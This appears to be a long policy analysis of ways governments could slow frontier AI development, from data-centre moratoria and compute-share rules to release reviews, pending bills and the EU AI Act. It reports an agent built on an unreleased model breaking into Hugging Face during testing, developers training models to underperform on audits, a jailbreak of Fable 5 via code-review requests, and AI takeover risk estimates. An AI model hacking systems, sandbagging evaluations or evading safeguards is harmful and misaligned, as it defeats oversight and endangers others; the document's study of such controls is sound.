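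A ban on starting new projects would let crews finish the ones they had begun. Compute would grow almost as usual through 2027, because nearly all the capacity due that year has at least reached site work. The shortfall in compute would come a year or more later, possibly after the ban had ended, and companies would have time to arrange for compute elsewhere. By 2028, AI might also be doing more of the research, which would make a shortage of chips less effective at slowing progress.

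### Where the building would go instead

Critics of moratoria say that data centres will move elsewhere. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, argued that whatever their state refused would go somewhere else, perhaps to Virginia or overseas.

The evidence that limits on building push data centre projects elsewhere is mostly forecasts. Tim Woodruff of Modo Energy suggests that smaller cloud companies may now push harder on their projects on the Midwestern and Californian grids. Analysts who spoke to Reuters also thought projects might shift to other states, but neither account names a project that has moved. In the cases SemiAnalysis describes, builders avoided the restrictions or waited. SpaceX's planned data centre in Brownsville, Texas, is on land that the city removed from its boundaries,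 so the city's moratorium does not apply. In Pennsylvania, the builder NorthPoint is still pursuing a site after a township's pause delayed local approval into 2027.

Moving to another state would still be easy for many projects. About half of the capacity that Rystad expects but builders have not yet started is in states with no statewide pause and no change of regulator. Democratic governors will run states with 77% of the capacity announced for 2027 to 2030, but most of them campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs. A state can therefore slow building within its borders without slowing frontier AI much, whereas projects could not avoid a federal freeze by moving to another state.

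Builders can also avoid limits on grid connections by generating their own power. About half of the planned data-centre capacity in Texas is at sites that would generate some or all of their own electricity, and Wood Mackenzie finds that Texas has four times as much of this capacity planned as any other state. The August order did not cover sites that could run without the grid, but the September order did, because those sites still needed air and stormwater permits. Limiting only grid connections would give builders another reason to install gas turbines.

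A federal freeze would have a larger gap, because companies could build abroad. In the table above, this cuts the delay from 12 months to as little as three. No moratorium has yet clearly driven an American project overseas, but state and local pauses give builders little reason to go that far. Other countries would also need enough sites and electricity for the additional chips, and Korolov (2026) notes in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that many places around the world already have moratoria.

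The export ban in S. 4214 would address this objection by keeping the chips out of foreign sites. But it would also stop most growth in AI compute worldwide, and allied governments would probably resist it.

Another objection is that a freeze affects customers as well as research, and each developer would decide which to cut. If Anthropic moved half of its customers' compute to research, its research compute would rise by about a fifth, as much as it normally gains in two months, but it would lose a lot of revenue. Frontier developers could instead outbid other users for compute. Hospitals and smaller firms might then pay more for AI while frontier research lost very little, which would be a poor result for a government worried mainly about new models.

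China would also keep building. If its compute grew 3.3-fold in a year when America's did not grow, America's tenfold advantage would shrink to about threefold. A freeze that delayed American developers by eight months would erase their current lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Chinese developers might slow down, though, because they learn a good deal from American models and depend partly on chips that the United States can withhold. The risk of China catching up is a serious objection to a year without construction, but a weak one to pauses like those in Texas and New York, which delay the frontier by a few weeks at most.

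## Rules on training and on how developers use their compute

A freeze on data centres takes compute from hospitals and researchers. A government could instead let developers keep their chips and restrict only the research they do on them, to delay new models while keeping existing services running.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed four rules in *How to pace the US frontier*: a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a minimum age for the models that help with AI research, and a ceiling on the risk each company may create. The group would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and then move to rules that let training resume. It would use either the compute shares or the age limit, but not both.

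### A temporary pause

The pause would cover internal models as well as released ones. One way to enforce it is to let developers use their compute only to serve outside customers and make them leave the rest idle. Auditors would then only need to check that no chips were training models or running experiments, which is much easier than judging an experiment's purpose.

Some progress would continue during the pause. Staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company could generate training data in advance and use it when the pause ended. Companies would also keep receiving chips. The pause therefore works best as a stopgap, which is how the AI Futures Project presents it.

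### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

An inference minimum requires a developer to use at least a set share of its compute to serve outside customers. The AI Futures Project suggests 70%, with another 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, including training.

This would require Anthropic to more than double the compute it uses to serve paying customers, which accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Nobody knows whether customers would buy that much more at today's prices. If they didn't, Anthropic would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

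A developer could get around the inference minimum by selling access to a friendly company, which would use the model to generate training data and send it back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. It also wants auditors inside each company to check that compute reported as customer use is really used by customers.

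Safety research is harder to check, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish this research, so a company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for all of the compute and share the results with its competitors. But a company that must publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. The group would start with a minimum share of 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share to 25% only if the results were mostly about safety.

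A minimum share of compute for safety research might not slow the frontier at all on its own. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a developer can take this share from the compute that serves its customers. Capability research then keeps its share, and every new capability arrives on its original date. In the AI Futures Project's plan, it is the 70% of compute set aside for customers that limits research.

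### Why a fixed share has to be tightened

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides a simple way to estimate how much such a squeeze would slow research:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is the developer's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. F is the capability of its best model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of that capability.

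F runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project members' median estimates for the first milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Gan again assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research and that total compute doubles every six months. Without a rule, F takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, a figure from the AI Futures Project's example.

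Suppose a government cuts the research share of compute from 50% to 5%. Research compute falls to a tenth, and the pace of research falls to the square root of a tenth, or about 32% of what it was. But total compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, and by then 5% of it is as much as 50% was at the start. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same numbers, compute growth alone doubles the pace of research every year if the research share stays fixed.

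A developer under the 5% limit therefore ends up with the research compute it would otherwise have had 20 months earlier. The total delay approaches 20 months but never exceeds it, however long the limit stays in place. This maximum depends on how fast compute grows but not on the exponent, which is one of the least certain numbers in the model. The maximum delay would be 23 months if compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of chips, and 17 months if it grew fivefold.

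Growth could well speed up under an inference minimum, because a developer that serves more customers earns more money to spend on chips. Gan leaves this out of the model but warns that a company under a share rule could invest to restore its speed.

To hold research compute at its reduced level, the government would have to halve the share every six months, from 5% to 2.5% and then to 1.25% after a year. Limiting the amount of research compute instead of its share would avoid these revisions. The pace would still rise as better models made research more productive, by up to ten times over the whole range in Gan's scenario.

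The AI Futures Project would instead adjust the shares according to how fast models were improving. Auditors would test internal models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably including benchmarks that developers had not seen. A developer could train its models to do badly on these tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained models to underperform.

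### Where in the scenario each rule slows progress

Two rules that cause the same total delay can cause it at very different levels of capability. Gan's equation gives the following times, to the nearest month, for rules that start when F is 0:

| Rule | Months for the lower half of the range | Months for the upper half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 12-month pause, then no rule | 21 | 2 | 23 |
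| Research share of 5% | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| Research share of 10% | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| No research with models under nine months old | 20 | 6 | 26 |

The 10% row is the more realistic version of the AI Futures Project's plan. The group assumes that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research, which reduces the total delay from 15 months to 10.

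Nearly all of the delay from a fixed share comes in the lower half of the range. With a 5% share, the upper half still takes only four months. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness because it expects the most dangerous period to come late, when AI could also help most with safety research.

A one-year pause does even less to slow the later period. The first new models after the pause arrive 12 months late, but the developer resumes research with four times as much compute as it had when it stopped. It then gets through the upper half faster than it would have with no rule and reaches the end only five months late. A freeze on data centres during the pause would prevent this catch-up and preserve the full 12-month delay.

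A share rule that lasts only a year also loses a large part of its effect over time. If the government lifts a 5% limit after 12 months, the developer is about seven months behind at that point but less than four months behind by the end of the range. The early delay is similar to the delay from halving the growth of research compute for a year.

### A minimum age for models that do research

Under the age limit, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell stronger models. Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old model has about a sixth of the newest model's time horizon.

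This rule mainly slows the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, it slows research by only about a sixth at the start, when nine months of progress makes a modest difference. Later, models improve so fast that nine months makes a very large difference, and the upper half of the range takes twice as long as it would without the rule. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should not mind the rule, because if they are right it will have little downside.

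Auditors would have to inspect each model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. This would be hard because an engineer who uses a new model to fix ordinary software may be fixing the software that trains the next one. Regulators would also have to decide whether a small update makes an old model new. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies used them as loopholes.

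In Gan's model, part of the danger comes simply from having powerful models in use, so each additional month at high capability levels also adds risk unless safety research reduces it. If safety research achieved nothing, an age limit strict enough to cause a year's delay would raise the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for compute shares that caused the same delay.

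### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as a company's employees, would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period will lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and could, for example, require each company to stay below 1% a month. A company near the limit could slow down, but it could also switch to safer methods or withdraw a model that had misbehaved.

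One per cent a month is a very high limit for a risk of this kind. If three companies each stayed at it for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 60%. The group notes that the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. The group chose its limit because it puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if companies go through the 18 months at full speed. Gan cites far lower estimates, with one forecasting group giving a 25% chance of a takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers giving medians of 5 to 10%.

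A ceiling would slow progress mostly at high capability levels. In Gan's scenario, developers moving at full speed would first exceed a ceiling close to the suggested one in month 13 of 18.

The government could not know in advance how long a delay the ceiling would cause. Gan sets the ceiling so that it causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If safety research is half as productive, the same ceiling causes a 25-month delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, a 52-month delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so a government might abandon the ceiling long before the longer delays ended. With rules on compute shares, by contrast, the government could predict the delay but not the effect on risk.

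Companies would also have strong reasons to pressure the assessors, and nobody could prove an estimate wrong before a catastrophe happened. A hostile government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder to do with a compute share, because the share is the same for every company and others can check it. For a government that does not yet have trusted institutions for assessing risk, the ceiling is the hardest of the four rules to run well.

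### Checking what happens inside a company

All four rules depend on outsiders knowing what a developer does with its compute. Developers rent most of their chips from a few cloud companies, so an auditor could establish a developer's total compute fairly easily by comparing its records with theirs. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can also tell training from inference.

The distinction between training and inference is of limited use because, in the later stages of training, a model learns from large numbers of its own answers, and producing those answers is inference. A meter on the chips would show how heavily they were used, but not whether an answer went to a customer or was used to train the next model.

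Auditors would therefore need more than power readings. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access, from asking a company questions and running benchmarks on its models to working inside the company every day. It compares an ordinary employee's access with what METR has had at Anthropic. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice to check compute shares. The group thinks embedded auditors would be enough for a rule within one country, without new hardware.

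American law does not yet require any of this access. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a bill requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits could give the government a basis for enforcing a slowdown later, although the bill would not order one.

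The Institute for Progress also wants the government to invest in better methods of checking. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works with developers on testing, help lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware for testing verification tools, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for its wider work.

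### Thresholds on training compute

A law that restricts advanced AI must define it, by what a model can do or by how much compute went into training it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use a capability definition in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced later that month.

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. It would require federal approval before release. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar as saying that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build better versions of themselves without human input. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a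 "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office that predates the bill's introduction, covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A court might have found that some current models already met the earlier definition. Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity or overthrow the government.

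Definitions based on what a model can do are hard to apply before training, because a developer cannot be sure of a model's capabilities until it has trained the model, though it does know the training compute in advance. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

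An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that speed in large training runs. At that rate, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the threshold. OpenAI, whose data centres hold the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, could reach it in under two days. Today, the threshold would separate frontier developers from almost everyone else.

A fixed compute threshold would not catch models of a given capability for long. If methods improve threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 operations next year and 10^25 the year after. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it will take 10^25 next year. Regulators would therefore have to cut the threshold by a factor of ten every one or two years to keep catching a particular dangerous capability. If they wanted to catch only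 frontier models, they would have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing and ordinary models will eventually pass 10^26 too.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement protects developers from an overreaching official, but makes it very difficult to revise the threshold as fast as methods change.

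Developers can also make a model more capable without passing a training-compute threshold. They can run it longer on each answer after training, or train it by distillation from a stronger model. A simple count would miss the compute used to train that stronger model. Distillation is more worrying for regulators because it lets a smaller developer reach a dangerous capability without a large training run.

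A government could use a threshold as a hard cap on the size of training runs, instead of as a trigger for oversight. This would slow the frontier less than a limit on all research compute, because developers could still use their growing stock of chips for experiments, which take up most research compute, and methods would keep improving at close to their usual rate. The best guide to the delay is therefore the earlier lower bound for a compute freeze, which implies that holding training runs at their current size for a year would set the frontier back by roughly four to six months. Developers could shorten that delay by moving the compute they would have used for larger runs into more experiments.

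### What a president could do without Congress

The AI Futures Project says the government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". This is plausible practically, since a few companies could stop their training runs within days. The claim is much weaker legally, because the group gives no legal argument for it and accepts that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress.

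The most promising existing statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A president who wanted to go further could argue that moving compute away from dangerous research is an allocation of facilities for national defence. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to secure production, and an order to stop research would be a much larger step than a demand for reports. The Act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met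 without serious disruption. A compute share for customers would be especially hard to justify, because it would send most of the chips to civilian users.

Other powers are less suited to regulating training. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and American companies training models in American data centres hardly meet that requirement. Export law does not cover domestic research.

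A president who acted without clear authority could lose quickly in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later. If an order to stop AI research had similarly weak legal grounds, it might last no longer, although even a pause of a few weeks could be valuable if a training run looked dangerous.

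The current administration has relied on developers' consent. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The decision to make the process voluntary may reflect the president's preferences more than the limits of the law. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

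### What Congress could do, and how long it would take

Congress has much clearer authority, because it can regulate interstate commerce, which plainly includes frontier AI. Developers could still challenge particular provisions, for example by arguing that a duty to publish safety research compels speech or takes their trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1984 as property that the Constitution can protect. These arguments are a bigger threat to the publication rule than to a pause or an inference minimum.

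A statute can take effect on the day the president signs it if it contains the rule itself. If it leaves the details to an agency, the agency will normally have to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. For a major rule this often takes a year or more, and companies can then sue. A new agency also needs time to set up before it can start writing rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. S. 2938 would allow 360 days just for a plan for permanent oversight. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the plan would have to consider options as strong as nationalisation.

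If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year. An agency could easily spend that year setting compute shares for models that developers had already replaced.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids this problem by pausing development as soon as it becomes law. Development would resume once the new department was working, so a slow agency would lengthen the pause instead of postponing it. The bill would therefore slow AI development more than any of the AI Futures Project's later rules, but it also gives opponents a good reason to resist it, since nobody could say when the pause would end. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Like the data-centre moratorium, it will lapse in January and could be vetoed if it returns.

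### Preparing now and slowing later

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government prepare for a slowdown without starting one. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications or making AI safer.

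The institute prefers to wait because it finds good evidence that developers are automating their research, but much less for claims about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It also points out that a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. The slowdown it has in mind is milder than the AI Futures Project's, since AI might still improve much faster than it does today even after a company passed a threshold.

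The two groups are closer on what to do now. Both want more information from companies and better ways to check it. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin around when AI fully automates software engineering, but its members disagree on whether to impose them today. They agree on trying out moderate limits, and suggest starting with a safety minimum of 5 to 20%.

The institute has five criteria for near-term policies, which help to compare the four rules. It wants policies that target only dangerous work, let existing AI keep spreading, have little downside if the danger never appears, do not penalise cautious companies and are hard to misuse. An inference minimum helps existing AI spread because it gives customers more compute, but it restricts harmless research along with dangerous research. A risk ceiling is better targeted but easier to misuse. The age limit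 comes closest to meeting all five criteria, provided auditors can recognise AI research.

A government that waits for a threshold may respond too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed reaches the middle of the capability range in month 15 and the end in month 18. A government that set its threshold at the middle would have three months to notice, decide and act. It could not write a major rule in that time, let alone create an agency. The institute's approach would work only if Congress had authorised the response and auditors were inside the companies before anyone passed the threshold.

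## Rules on releasing and using AI models

Governments have rarely restricted research inside AI companies. Most existing rules apply once a company offers a finished model to customers or those customers use it.

A government can require approval before a company releases a model, impose duties such as accident reporting once the model is on sale, and forbid or limit particular uses, such as in hiring. None of these rules directly takes compute away from research. A company barred from selling a new model can usually still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one.

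Release approval can slow research by postponing revenue. Suppose approval delays every new model, and all the revenue from it, by a month. If the developer paid for compute only out of that revenue, its compute would also arrive a month late, and by the delay rule so would the frontier. Late revenue could therefore delay the frontier by at most a month. The actual delay is probably close to zero, because Anthropic, for example, orders much of its compute well ahead and has large cash reserves. A developer can also submit a model for review while it prepares the launch.

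Each model would come out a month after its original date, so the delay would not build up from one model to the next and the pace would stay the same. Customers would notice a modest difference, because at the recent rate of progress, the best public model on any given day would have a time horizon about 18% shorter than without the review.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt research and internal use. Nothing suggests that registration explains why Chinese models trail American ones.

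### Why the United States suspended Claude Fable 5

US government review of AI models before release began as a voluntary arrangement. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

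President Trump added a second voluntary review on 2 June with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The review covers models that the director of the National Security Agency designates based on a classified test of hacking ability. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The final order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

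Ten days later the government took a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that stop it from helping with most hacking tasks. The Commerce Department believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that could have given the public some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for selected users. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models.

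The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic disputed the danger of the jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and argued that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. A partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reportedly found the jailbreak. The government's letter contained no details,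 so outsiders know the technical case mainly from Anthropic.

Commerce let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for later models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what had changed technically.

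Even if the order had stopped all of Anthropic's research for those 18 days, it would have delayed only that company, and by only 18 days. The order did not forbid training, but it barred foreign employees from the company's best models. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so a similar order lasting a year could have slowed research considerably.

### From voluntary review to something like a licence

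OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners instead, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) describes officials deciding which organisations may use new models early, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described his department's work on Fable 5 as "analyze and approve".

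Critics with different politics call this a licensing system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. This is persuasive because OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks after it saw the action against Anthropic.

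The legal authority for a compulsory permit system is weak. The executive order does not give the government power to block a release, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a basis in statute. Export law allowed the government to act against Anthropic, but National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. No court has ruled on it, since Anthropic complied and negotiated.

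Developers also have few published rules to rely on. The White House finished a detailed framework for the reviews in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and who has seen it. Secrecy makes favouritism easier and the length of any future delay impossible to predict.

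### The gap between internal and public models

Much of the work done with frontier models happens before the public can use them. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it to a handful of partners, but the public didn't get Fable 5 until June. Anthropic's own staff could have used such models even earlier. The two-month gap is substantial because, at the current pace, a model two months newer has a time horizon nearly 50% longer.

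A review that delays releases but doesn't restrict internal use widens the gap between the models customers get and the stronger ones the developer's researchers use. If AI is already doing much of the research, as METR found at Anthropic, the developer loses very little from the delay.

Unreleased models can also cause harm. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The agent used a model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule that applied only at release would not yet have applied.

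The secret American framework may partly restrict how companies use their own models internally. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says that employees face limits on using a new model during its 30-day review. It is unclear whether the limits cover all of a company's copies of the model or only the one it sets up for the government. If they cover all copies, they amount to a one-month version of the minimum age that the AI Futures Project proposes for models that do research. A month-old model has more than four fifths of the newest model's time horizon, so the effect would be small.

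The review also focuses mainly on hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at AI research but only average at hacking might never qualify for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if the criteria are narrow, the review is too short, or a major developer declines to take part.

### Four bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to give the government formal powers over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares three of the proposals. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers emergencies.

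| Proposal | When it applies | What the government could do | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Refuse a licence | Not covered by the licence |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external use | Block release and limit how fast capabilities grow | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend development, release or internal use | Covered in an emergency |
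| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Mostly not covered |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write current US practice into law, with independent organisations testing the models. That would make decisions more predictable and easier to challenge in court. It would do little to slow frontier AI development, for the same reason that the current reviews don't.

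The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes much further. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.) Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. CAISI could also require a developer to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or of the inputs to their development. Research compute is one such input, so the bill could support the compute limits that the AI Futures Project proposes and delay frontier AI progress by many months.

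Most of this would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. At the recent rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency stop orders would start almost immediately, and for the first 18 months it would be the only part of the bill that could slow a developer much.

The FRONTIER Act, the auditing bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced together, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development as well as its release in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan has been rewriting the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Lau and colleagues report that her version would add audits for recursive self-improvement and override only weaker state laws. An emergency order would slow one company while it lasted, but the frontier would still advance if a close rival kept working.

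Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic spent more than five times that amount on compute each day in the third quarter, so the fine alone might not stop a determined company.

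Rep. Ted Lieu's bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies only to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. A system must also have cost more than $100 million to train and, if its operator sells access, have earned at least $500 million the year before. If each new model counted as a separate system, the bill would not cover the newest ones for much of their commercial life.

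Any of these bills could change a lot before a vote. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no agreement yet on the core ideas, and even a Democratic Congress would face a president who prefers companies to police themselves. A licensing law might also face First Amendment challenges, though it would be more likely to survive if it applied regardless of a model's output than if it controlled that output.

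California may act first. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on this with the legislature from January. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, which gives California more influence over them than most countries have. But companies can move research to other states much more easily than they can leave the United States.

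### What the European Union can require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Act does not require approval before release.

The strictest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938, and about 750 H100s could reach it in a year.

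The Commission can demand information and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would make its maximum fine in 2026 about $138 million. That is little more than a day of its recent compute spending, and far less than it would lose without access to the European market.

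These powers apply only partly to research. The Act generally exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. If a company sells the model in the EU, it must also consider serious risks from developing it. But if a company trains a model in Texas and uses it only for its own research, most of the duties would probably not apply.

Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses of AI. Since February 2025, the Act has banned a few, including social scoring and most systems that read employees' emotions. It also sets conditions for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or judging who gets a loan. Companies will need to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee these systems. The conditions were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

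Rules like these affect the frontier only by reducing what customers pay. Suppose, as an extreme case, that European customers provided a fifth of a developer's revenue and all left at once. In the earlier example, a one-time loss of that size delayed research by about two weeks. The high-risk rules would cost the developer much less, since most customers could meet the conditions and keep buying.

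### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT offers a rare chance to measure the effects of restricting AI use. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its handling of personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

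David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

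Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Google searches and at traffic on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier patterns matched Italy's. Interest in tools for bypassing blocks rose sharply after the ban, which suggests that many programmers soon regained access. The data do not show whether the people whose output fell were the ones using those tools.

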